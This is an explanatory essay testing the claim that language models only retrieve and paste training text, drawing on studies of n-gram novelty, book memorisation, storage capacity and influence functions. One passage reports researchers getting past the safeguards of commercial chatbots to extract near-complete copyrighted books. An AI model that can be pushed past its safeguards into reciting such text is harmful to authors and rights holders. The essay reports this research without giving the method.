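# Do language models only search and copy? The evidence from translation and transliteration

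## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some opening words, it computes which words are likely to follow, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and translate. People disagree about how the models do this. Some critics make the search claim, which is that a model finds relevant passages in its training text (the documents its developers trained it on) and pastes them together, changing the language, customary phrasing or script as requested. Their opponents hold that a model learns general rules in training, and that these rules also work on requests that no document answers.

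The search claim treats translation as a minor last step, applied to a passage the model has already found. Yet *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), a forum post on the limits of language models, lists translation among the abilities that surprised nearly everyone, since the early models had trained mostly on English. If translating is itself the hard part, the search claim leaves out most of what needs explaining by taking it for granted.

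### How a language model produces text

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild 2025) says that a word usually takes one to three tokens. The model uses the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, to compute a probability for every possible next token, written $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it, and repeats the computation.

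The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable constants are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In an example from *Process vs. Product*, the right next word is "Paris", so developers adjust the weights to make "Paris" more likely and everything else less likely. They then do the same with other text, trillions of times. The usual measure of error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The error is 2.3 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9.

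Training lowers the model's prediction error by any means available. The model could store a particular sentence about Paris or learn a rule that covers capitals in general. Nobody can tell from the training objective alone which of the two a given model has done, so we need experiments to settle the dispute.

After pretraining, developers train the model on instructions paired with good replies, and then by reward. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes how the makers of recent "reasoning" models first train on many examples of written-out working and then use reward to encourage long working before the answer. Reward complicates the search claim a little, because the model itself wrote the rewarded text, so some of what shapes the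 weights never appeared on any web page. A defender of the claim can answer that reward only makes the model more likely to use what it had already stored in pretraining, and nothing in the description of the method rules this out.

### Three meanings of "search"

The word covers three quite different activities, and people slide between them.

One possible meaning is that the model searches its training text. Since a model has only its weights when it answers, this would have to mean that the weights hold passages in compressed form and that computing the next token amounts to looking one up. The compression would have to be severe. For example, 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, while ten trillion tokens at about four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, two hundred times as much. A model of that size could keep some of its training text word for word and a vaguer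 trace of much more, but it could not keep everything.

Many chat products can send a query to an ordinary search engine and insert the results into the prompt. Nobody disputes that this is search, but it contaminates experiments, so a test of the claim that models only search has to switch the web tool off. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives an example from *The Gostak*, a text adventure in an invented vocabulary for which players have posted dictionaries online. Models with web access can find these dictionaries, but without it they fail completely at translating the vocabulary unless they first get to play the game.

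Then there is search through candidate solutions, which is what a chess program does when it tries a move, follows out the replies, and backs up if the line is bad. This is close to the opposite of looking something up. When Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, compared language models to compressed search engines in late 2023, he complained almost in the same breath that they failed at puzzles which require backtracking and trying things out. There is no contradiction: he was granting them the first kind of search and denying them the last. (His complaint has aged. The forum post on generality now carries a note that o1-preview, a reasoning model of 2024, did much better on exactly the block-stacking puzzles that earlier models had failed.)

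### The claim as a procedure

Stated so that someone could test it, the search claim says that a model does the following:

1. It finds stored text that matches the request.
2. It copies that text, or joins pieces of several texts.
3. It re-expresses the result in the customary phrasing of the target language or style. This is idiom translation.
4. It maps the symbols into another script by rule, if the request calls for that. This is transliteration.

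Suppose a user asks a model to put "it's raining cats and dogs" into Hindi, in Latin letters. A common Hindi equivalent is मूसलाधार बारिश हो रही है, which describes rain coming down in streams as thick as pestles. Its first word joins *mūsal*, a pestle, to *dhār*, a stream. On the search account, the model first matches the request to something in its store, perhaps a list of English idioms with their Hindi counterparts, or an explanation that the phrase means heavy rain. It then copies the relevant words, replacing the cats and dogs with the pestle. If it translated word by word instead, it would produce the sort of nonsense that *Improving LLM Abilities in Idiomatic Translation* (Donthi, Spencer and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent, and which that paper illustrates with "break a leg". Finally, the model maps the Devanagari letters to Latin ones and gets *mūslādhār bāriś ho rahī hai*, or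 in the everyday spelling without accents, *musladhar barish ho rahi hai*.

Even that last step takes more than replacing each letter. A Devanagari consonant carries a short *a* unless another sign overrides it, so a strict letter-by-letter mapping of the first word gives *mūsalādhāra*. Hindi speakers drop two of those vowels. To match how they write the word in Latin letters, a model needs either a rule for when the vowel is silent or a memory of that spelling.

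The example is too easy to test the claim. Many Hindi speakers type their language in Latin letters, and the English phrase is popular with language teachers, so the finished line may well be on some web page in exactly the form requested. If so, the first two steps are enough to produce it. A model that had learned Hindi idiom and spelling would give the same line, so the correct output doesn't show which account is right. An informative test would have to ask for an idiom that nobody has paired with Hindi, or for a newly invented script.

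The claim also comes in different strengths, the strongest being that a model copies verbatim. Sag's *The Fallacy of Compression* collects statements of this kind to dispute them. Alex Reisner wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models copy and do not learn. At a May 2025 hearing in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit against the developer of Claude, the view of the plaintiffs' expert was described as "repeating over and over the training data over and over again". Sag calls the compression argument technically accurate but thoroughly misleading.

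In a more careful version of the claim, the model recombines and paraphrases its sources. The output then need not share a long string with any source, but its content still comes from them in pieces. The most permissive version adds idiom translation and transliteration, as in the four steps above. Parts of it come from Howard's remark about compressed search engines and from the views of Chiang, Kambhampati and Shalizi, discussed next, but the four-step procedure is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any of them. It is still worth considering because it is the version that could be true even if models rarely copy word for word.

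This version is also the most at risk of becoming empty. If there is no limit on how loose the match or how powerful the adaptation can be, any output counts as found and adapted text. The natural limit is that adaptation may change how something is expressed but not its content. The claim then fails for any correct answer whose content is in none of the model's sources.

### What the two camps disagree about

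The best-known statement of the paraphrasing version is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). It begins with a Xerox photocopier that a German construction company used in 2013. A floor plan gave three rooms areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13, because the photocopier had compressed the image by storing one label for several that looked alike. Chiang argues that ChatGPT is a similarly compressed copy of the web, which keeps the gist but loses the wording. In his view, because ChatGPT fills the gaps with fluent sentences, its errors look as crisp as the wrong numbers on the copied plan, and users mistake its rephrasing for understanding.

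Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, accepts that models are useful. In *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) grants them "approximate omniscience" but objects to people who ascribe reasoning and planning to what he considers approximate retrieval. The word "approximate" matters because a database returns the record it holds or nothing, while a model returns something that resembles its training data, with no guarantee that it is true. In a companion paper, *Position: LLMs Can't Plan*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) recommend pairing the model with external programs that check its proposals. They also say that models can do more in such systems than serve as "simple" translators between formats. So a leading sceptic about planning treats converting one notation into another as the undemanding part, which is the assumption that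 the translation evidence calls into question.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi comes closest to the wording of the search claim and draws the least deflating conclusion from it. In his slides *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), he calls generative AI "information retrieval and synthesis" and says that it generates by formula. He adds that human culture is pretty formulaic too, "and that is OK". He calls the result mechanised tradition.

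On the other side, Erich Grunewald (2023) objects to the word "just" in *Against LLM reductionism*. He concedes that there is some truth in comparing models to pattern matchers and look-up tables, but thinks the comparisons imply conclusions nobody has argued for, above all that a model must fail on anything unlike its training text. One of his counterexamples is a very small network that researchers trained on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round to zero as hours do on a clock. For a long while it got only its training sums right, then fairly suddenly it got the others right too. When the researchers examined the network, they found that it was converting addition into rotation round a circle. It had no stored answers for the other sums, so it cannot have retrieved them. This proves that this kind of training can produce a rule, but the network was trained only on addition, so the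 case leaves open whether a chat model has a rule for Hindi idioms.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue against comparing language models to reference works, since language models can translate and do homework, which Wikipedia cannot. Their main evidence is that models recover much of the sense of passages whose content words have been replaced with newly invented nonsense words, which no one could look up. Some of these passages come from texts too recent to be in the training data. They also reverse Chiang's image, arguing that models have learned to remove the blur.

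This position is surprisingly close to Shalizi's. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas readily call what language models do pattern matching, and they think that people do it too. They borrow from the linguist Adele Goldberg the idea that a language consists of patterns ranging from the very specific to the very general. "Kick the bucket" is a fixed string. "To jog ___ memory" has a slot that accepts "her" but not "envelope's". Subject–verb–object–object, as in "Lisa bought Mary a book", is nearly all slots. A model that retrieves "kick the bucket" is recalling a piece of text, but if it suitably fills a frame with four open slots, most people would say it is applying a rule. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the pieces. The search claim is interesting only if the pieces are mostly actual passages, since every author recombines single words and bare grammatical frames.

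*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) argues for a position in between, which it calls "context-directed extrapolation". On this view, the prompt selects part of what the model learned in training, and the model extends the patterns there to the new case. For example, given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model will answer 12 because it has picked up the pattern of adding one to each sum. The paper takes this to refute the view that models are "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' term for systems that string words together by likelihood, because the most likely continuation of "8 + 3 =" is surely 11.

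That conclusion is too quick, because the model's probabilities depend on the entire prompt, and after two sums that are each one too high, 12 may well be the most likely continuation. The example does rule out a look-up based on only the last few symbols. Still, the middle position is useful because it predicts when models should resemble each caricature. When a task is close to the training text, memory is enough and the output resembles parroting. When it is somewhat further away, extrapolation works and resembles reasoning. When the relevant text does not exist, or the prompt fails to call it up, the model produces fluent falsehoods. On a standard scale of cognitive tasks from education research, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues place models at "understand" but not at the next level, "apply", which involves carrying a generalisation over to a new set of items without being given the generalisation.

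### Two attempts to settle it without experiments

Rothschild offers a pair of arguments that, if they worked, would make most of the evidence unnecessary.

A model could answer by pure copying only if the prompt and its answer already appeared together, as one sequence, in its training data. There is not enough text in the world for this to be true of most possible requests. If each position in a request has only ten sensible choices of token, there are $10^{20}$ possible requests of twenty tokens. A training set of ten trillion tokens has at most $10^{13}$ places where a twenty-token sequence could begin, so it could contain roughly one in ten million of those requests at most. People do not choose their requests at random, and many ask the same things, so a common phrase like "it's raining cats and dogs" is a poor test of whether a model is copying. But for unusual requests, it seems safe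 to conclude that models do not work by looking up the prompt.

Few of the critics think that language models rely on exact matches. In Chiang's account, a model stores the gist of its text and cannot return exact matches, and Kambhampati defines retrieval as approximate. If matching is loose enough, millions of different requests can lead to the same passage, and a request with no match as a whole may break into parts that have matches. The argument therefore rules out only the crudest kind of copying, which needs an exact match for the whole request.

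Rothschild's other argument is that even if a model answers with a passage from its training text, picking the right passage is itself "an extraordinarily difficult inference problem". The task is harder than that of an ordinary search engine, which picks relevant passages without being credited with inference. A search engine returns ten documents and leaves the rest to the reader, while a model has to produce a single continuation, token by token, that fits both the request and the text so far. No single passage is likely to satisfy a request in Hindi for a bedtime story about a tax inspector, written without the letter *k*.

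This argument is better, but it shows only that search good enough to produce these answers would include much of what the word "only" was supposed to exclude, not that models do anything besides search. How much it would include depends on the request. The choice is trivial for a well-known idiom, but nearly all the work on the bedtime story lies in choosing and fitting. So the argument has to be made task by task rather than once for language models in general.

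### Where the views predict different results

Five kinds of observation bear on the question. They do not all bear on the same version of the claim.

1. Overlap with sources. Verbatim copying predicts that long stretches of output will turn up word for word in the training text. Paraphrase predicts less of this, and translation almost none, since an English source and its Hindi rendering in Devanagari have no letters in common. Low overlap therefore counts heavily against the boldest version and hardly at all against the most permissive one.

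2. Dependence on particular documents. If a model found its answer somewhere, then taking that document out of the training text should damage the answer. Retraining a large model for each question is out of the reach of most researchers, so they rely on influence functions, which estimate how an output's probability would change if a training document had more or less weight. The search claim predicts that a few documents matter a great deal and that they contain the answer. A learned rule predicts a thin spread over many documents that share a method or a structure with the request.

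3. Failure where no source exists. This is the most direct test, and success is more informative than failure. A correct answer to a problem without any source counts against every version of the search claim. A wrong answer fits the search claim, but Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues predict it too, so it cannot decide between them. The hard part is to be sure about the missing source. Developers often keep their training data confidential, which is why experimenters turn to texts newer than the model, unpublished material, or languages and scripts of their own making.

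4. Sensitivity to frequency and wording. A store serves best what went into it often, so common idioms should come out better than rare ones, and a familiar problem better than the same problem in unfamiliar words. Højer makes the second half of this measurable. Let $x$ be a prompt and $t(x)$ a rewording that preserves its logic. The model is invariant to the rewording, to within $\epsilon$, if the distance between its two sets of next-token probabilities, $p(\cdot \mid x)$ and $p(\cdot \mid t(x))$, is at most $\epsilon$. Searching for stored wording should give a large $\epsilon$ and a general rule a small one. This is a matter of degree, however, and some sensitivity proves little. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas mention adults who can define an even number perfectly well and still mistake 798 for an odd one.

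5. Language-independent representations. Researchers can look inside a model and ask whether "rain" and *bāriś* set off the same internal activity. A store of English passages and Hindi passages would have no need of anything in common between them; a system that translates by way of meaning would. The search claim has a reply available, which is that the store is indexed by meaning, so that an English request can find a Hindi passage. But anyone who gives that reply has accepted that the finding step works on content which the model has already separated from the words of any one language.

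## How much of what models write is copied, and how far would copying get them?

To measure copying, researchers cut a text into overlapping runs of words and look up each run in the training text. A run of $n$ words is an n-gram, so "the cat sat down" contains three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. An n-gram is novel if it occurs nowhere in the training text. The share of novel n-grams rises steeply with $n$, whether a person or a model wrote the text, because almost any sensible pair of words already occurs in the training text, while almost no run of twenty words does.

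Reading trillions of words for each look-up would take far too long, so the search programs use an index. One common kind, a suffix array, lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a suffix array index called infini-gram to search the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Finding a phrase in a list that long takes about 42 halvings.

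The resulting percentages mean little without a human baseline. If about 80% of a model's 3-grams appear in text it has already seen, that alone does not show plagiarism, because Wikipedia articles from outside the training text score 69% on the same test.

### Short phrases and long ones

Those figures come from *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a set of tests called RAVEN. The four models it tested are now old. Three were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model received the first 500 words or so of an unfamiliar document and wrote about 1,000 more. The baseline was the document's real continuation.

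The models produced a smaller share of novel short word sequences than people did. In the Wikipedia experiments, 6% of the 2-grams in the human text were novel, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For 3-grams, the figures were 31% and 17% to 22%. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text was slightly more novel than the human text, and fewer than 5% of the models' 10-grams were copies. If the models had joined long copied passages together, their text would have contained many long matches, with novelty mainly where the passages met.

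These results depend partly on how the program chose each word. In the main experiments, it chose from the 40 most likely candidates. When McCoy and colleagues let it choose from the whole vocabulary, the models' text was more novel than people's, even in its word pairs, but the writing got worse. Novelty alone doesn't show that a model writes well, since random words would score 100%.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the models were only putting new words into old sentence structures. They used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to compare sentences with the words stripped away. About 67% of GPT-2's sentences had an overall structure that no training sentence had, compared with 65% for the human baseline. For the three Wikipedia models, the figure was between 83% and 87%, compared with a human baseline of 82%. Any templates the models used were therefore mostly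 smaller than a sentence.

GPT-2 also made up words, such as "Brazilianisms", and formed 72 of 74 new plurals correctly. It wrote "LHAWs" after seeing "LHAW" only in the text it was continuing, never in training, so it can't have retrieved the plural. It was much weaker on meaning. It wrote that "An old school English term is a Brazilianism", and only 28% of its new acronyms fitted the names they stood for, compared with 81% in the human text.

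GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of over 1,000 words from its training text word for word. Copied stretches of 100 words or more had appeared there over ten times on average, whereas a random stretch of 100 words typically appears once. One source was Wikipedia's 159 articles on individual runnings of the Boat Race, which repeat many of the same sentences.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that language models do not copy much, but results from larger models complicate that. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) built Rusty-DAWG, an index that finds matches of any length, and applied it to the Pythia family of open models. The models' text was more novel than human text for phrases of up to four words and less novel for longer ones, roughly the opposite of the RAVEN result. The larger Pythia models also copied more than the smaller ones, while McCoy and colleagues had found no clear effect of size.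 Differences in how the models chose words may explain part of the reversal, but the RAVEN result for long phrases evidently does not hold for every model.

### What chat models reuse in ordinary work

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chat models of that year everyday requests, such as a travel blog post, a tutorial or a recommendation letter. The developers had not disclosed the models' training text, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web pages for matches instead. They counted every character in a string of at least 50 characters (about nine words) that also appeared in those pages.

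Such strings made up between 7% and 15% of the output, depending on the model. For comparison, Aerni and colleagues checked stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended, and the median human text contained none.

Many of the shared strings are common phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two writers could easily produce independently. But chance doesn't explain all of the overlap, because when the models wrote news articles about real events, it was almost twice as high for events from before the end of their training as for later ones. The type of writing mattered even more. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the stories written for an online fiction forum contained no shared strings.

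Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a shared string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. People produced the most blatant cases. Of 135 human-written film reviews that matched web text over at least 80% of their length, 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

In a side experiment that is more informative than the headline figures, an instruction not to reproduce existing text cut the average overlap of the Llama 3.1 models from around 16% to around 6%. If these models could only produce a paragraph by pasting, the instruction should have left them with little to write. They could evidently word the same material another way, although that could still be paraphrase.

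### Why low overlap settles so little

Low verbatim overlap refutes only the claim that models copy text word for word. Verbatim matching can miss a close paraphrase or a translated passage, which shares almost no wording with its source. For program code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables is enough to stop OLMoTrace from finding the source of longer snippets.

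Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, tried to catch paraphrases too. Their starting point is the share of words in a text that belong to no matching sequence of at least $L$ words. If matches of five words or more cover 60 words of a 100-word passage, its uniqueness at $L=5$ is 40%. The Creativity Index adds up these shares over increasing lengths:

$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{n \ge L} \text{uniq}(x, n)$$

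The reference text was 900 million web documents. A program searched it for exact matches, then for near matches, which it identified by comparing the meanings of the words in two phrases.

When only exact matches counted, passages from published novels scored 52% higher than passages by models of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation. When near matches counted as well, they scored 102% higher. For OLMo, an earlier relative of the model above, the gap in uniqueness at eleven words grew from 3.7 to 16.3 percentage points. So a good part of what looks new in model text has a near match on the web, and this is more common in model text than in professional fiction.

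The matches were also concentrated in fewer documents. On average, 13 documents covered half of a model's passage, compared with 41 for a human passage. This is probably the best evidence from overlap studies that models recombine their sources.

This does not show that a model found and used those documents. The program picked the 13 from hundreds of millions after the passage was written, as the set that covered it best. A writer with conventional taste would score badly even without having read any of them, and the humans in the comparison were published authors, not average writers. Further training on human preferences lowered the models' index by 30% on exact matches but by only 9% when near matches counted. Lu and colleagues take this to suggest that the models converged on a style people like.

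OLMoTrace shows the same difficulty in single answers. It highlights long, unusual phrases in a reply and shows the training documents that contain them. When OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, its line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in the training data. But people normally write the calculation that way, and the match does not show where the rest of the solution came from. When a human expert rated the matching documents' relevance to the exchange on a scale from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output.

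### Books that models know by heart

These averages cover very different texts, and the results for a few texts are quite different from the rest. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. At closely spaced points throughout each book, they gave a model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least one in a thousand.

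A threshold of one in a thousand is stricter than it may sound, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. To reach it over 50 tokens, a model must give the right token a probability of about 87% on average (by the geometric mean), and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. As a check, the researchers ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, every passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of at least a trillion.

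Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. But it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a near-perfect copy of the whole book. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta.

The 0.6% average is spread unevenly across books. A model holds large parts of a few books and almost nothing of most, with many cases in between. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies covered 4% and 6%. It covered about 12% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of the book to start from, but nearly 80% when given 800, so the standard test misses some of what is stored.

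Repetition again seems to explain much of this. The most memorised books are often very popular. The two regions of *Beloved* that all seven of the largest models had memorised contain famous quotations that many websites repeat.

Commercial models have also memorized some books, despite safeguards against reciting them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four products in the late summer of 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They also recovered over 94% of each of three other books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attempts recovered 10% or less, and for one of the thirteen books they could not start extraction on any of the four products.

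These numbers can't be used to rank the products, because the researchers used different settings for each one and had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of the other two. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% doesn't show what its weights contain.

The tests on books show that models store verbatim text, and that this store can be large, but not that models answer questions from it. In every one of these tests, the model received the opening of a text and continued it, with each word helping to call up the next. A model may be able to do this without being able to search the text, just as a person who can recite a poem from its first line may be unable to say which line mentions a heron.

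### How much fits in the weights

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the most a model can store by training models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. The amount stored rises as the training set grows, then levels off when the model is full. Models built like GPT levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

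OLMo-2-32B has 32 billion weights, which gives

$$32 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{11} \text{ bits} \approx 14.4 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The model's training text is 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 18 terabytes at four bytes per token, which is nearly 1,300 times the capacity. Spread evenly over the text, the capacity is 0.025 bits per token, enough to store one yes-or-no answer for every forty tokens. Divided among the 3.2 billion training documents, it is 36 bits each, less than five letters take up at the usual eight bits per letter.

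The estimate is rough. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, so applying their figure to 32 billion is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares their figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, from experiments with made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment with random labels on very small networks gave about 0.8 bits per weight. Either of these lower figures would mean that the model could store even less.

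These figures confirm that the weights cannot hold the whole training text, and they also weaken Chiang's comparison of a model to a blurry copy. Thirty-six bits is too little to hold the gist of a document, let alone its wording. Documents do repeat each other, and a model needs to store a fact only once even if a thousand pages share it. But a record of what those pages have in common is not a copy of any one of them, and building such records from varied wording is a good part of what people mean by learning. Morris and colleagues observed something similar in their models, which memorised individual texts until they reached capacity, then memorised less of each text and began to generalise.

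However, 14.4 gigabytes is enough to store many well-known passages. Suppose that English prose can be compressed to about three bits per token. The model could then hold 38 billion tokens, or under 1% of its training text, if it held nothing else. That is about 380,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, so limited capacity can't rule out that the model has stored a particular well-known passage. The limit matters for rare material, which is where a search account most needs a stored source for each unusual request.

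### What actual copying systems can do

The infini-gram index began as a program that predicts text only by searching and copying. To guess the next token, it finds the longest ending of the text so far that also occurs in its collection, and bases its guess on what followed there. In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu, Min and colleagues report that the guess matched the next token in human-written text 47% of the time, and more often when the matching ending was longer.

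That is high for a method with no notion of grammar or meaning. It shows how much of ordinary prose is predictable from wording alone, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a model's fluency as proof of understanding. But the same paper found that the method can go badly wrong when it helps write a text instead of only predicting the next token. Because a long exact match guarantees only that the last few words fit, the method sometimes proposes an irrelevant word, and the text then follows that word off topic.

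In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Timothy Nguyen (2024) measured how often small language models' preferred next token agreed with at least one rule about which tokens follow which in the training text, including rules that ignore part of the preceding words. Lu and colleagues put the result at more than 70%. This figure overstates how well the rules alone could predict the models' choices, because Nguyen chose the best-fitting rule separately for each prediction, after seeing the model's answer. A system that ran on these rules would have to know beforehand which one to apply, and the rules do not contain that information.

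The experiment that bears most directly on the search claim gave a language model a real search to work with. Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Generalization through Memorization*, and their system, kNN-LM, has since been adapted for translation programs. A trained model goes through its training text once more. At each position, the system stores the list of numbers with which the model represents the text so far, together with the token that came next. Later, when the model is continuing a new text, the system finds the $k$ stored positions whose numbers are most similar and lets their next tokens vote. It then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

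$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{search}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the vote. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without any further training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

If the model had already been searching its training text effectively, a second search through the same text should have added little. The improvement suggests that the weights had lost details that the external store kept, as the capacity figures would predict. It also shows that looking things up is useful, so defenders of the search claim are right about that. But kNN-LM searches by comparing the model's internal numbers, not wording, and it can match two differently worded passages only because the model learned during training to represent them alike.

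## Which training documents does an answer depend on?

A text search can show that a document resembles an answer, but not that the answer depended on it. Influence functions estimate how much it did from the trained model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much an estimate depends on a single data point. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation fast enough for language models with up to 52 billion weights.

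### How the estimate works

Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that give the lowest average error over all $N$ documents:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is a document and $L(z_i, \theta)$ is the error that a model with weights $\theta$ makes in predicting it. Now add a little extra weight, $\epsilon$, to the error on one document, $z_m$. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of it, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ to deleting it. The best weights shift slightly, and so does anything computed from them, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Call that quantity $f$. The influence of $z_m$ on $f$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero:

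$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The rightmost term, $\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$, is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the error on this document changes as that weight changes. The Hessian, $H$, is a table describing how sharply the average error over the whole training text curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the slopes into a movement of the weights, which is small in directions that would worsen the predictions for other documents. Multiplying by $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ then gives the effect of that movement on the answer. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces error.

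Suppose a model has a single weight, $p$, which is the probability it gives to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Documents A and B continue with "Paris", and document C with "Lyon". The error is $-\ln p$ on A and B and $-\ln(1-p)$ on C, so the best value of $p$ is 2/3. At that value the slope is $-1.5$ for A and $3$ for C, and the curvature is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\right) = 4.5.$$

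If $f$ is $p$, A's influence is $1.5/4.5 = 1/3$ and C's is $-3/4.5 = -2/3$. Multiplying A's influence by $\epsilon = 1/3$ predicts that a second copy of A would raise $p$ from 0.67 to 0.78. Actual retraining would raise it to 0.75. The estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size. The error arises because the estimate is linear in $\epsilon$, while the true response is curved.

The toy model also shows that repetition can lower a document's score. The model learns only how often each sentence occurs, yet with 99 documents for Paris and one for Lyon, another copy of the Paris sentence would raise $p$ by only about 0.0001. A document can therefore have a tiny influence on an answer that the model has memorized.

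For a model with 52 billion weights, $H$ is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, or about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the table from two much smaller ones. They applied it only to the feed-forward layers and held fixed the attention components, which carry information between positions in the text. Calculating slopes for the whole training text still required too much computation, so they mostly scanned samples of at least ten million passages, each 512 tokens long.

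### What influences large and small models

Grosse and colleagues compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. A passage scores 1 if adding a second copy of it to the training data would multiply the probability of the entire answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model, and none of the eight answers plotted had a passage scoring above 1. No single passage comes close to accounting for an answer of several sentences, because the probability of any particular answer that long is far lower than one in 2.7.

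The influence was also uneven. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. But in a scan of this size, 1% is still tens of thousands of passages.

Apart from famous quotations, the researchers found no clear case in which a reply copied a whole sentence or followed the flow of ideas in a training paragraph. To check that their method could detect copying, they tested six well-known passages, and the most influential documents always contained the exact text. The top document for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top score for the first line of *Anna Karenina* was only 0.009, perhaps because so many pages quote that line. Low scores for individual documents therefore do not rule out memorisation, and the content of the influential documents is more informative than their scores.

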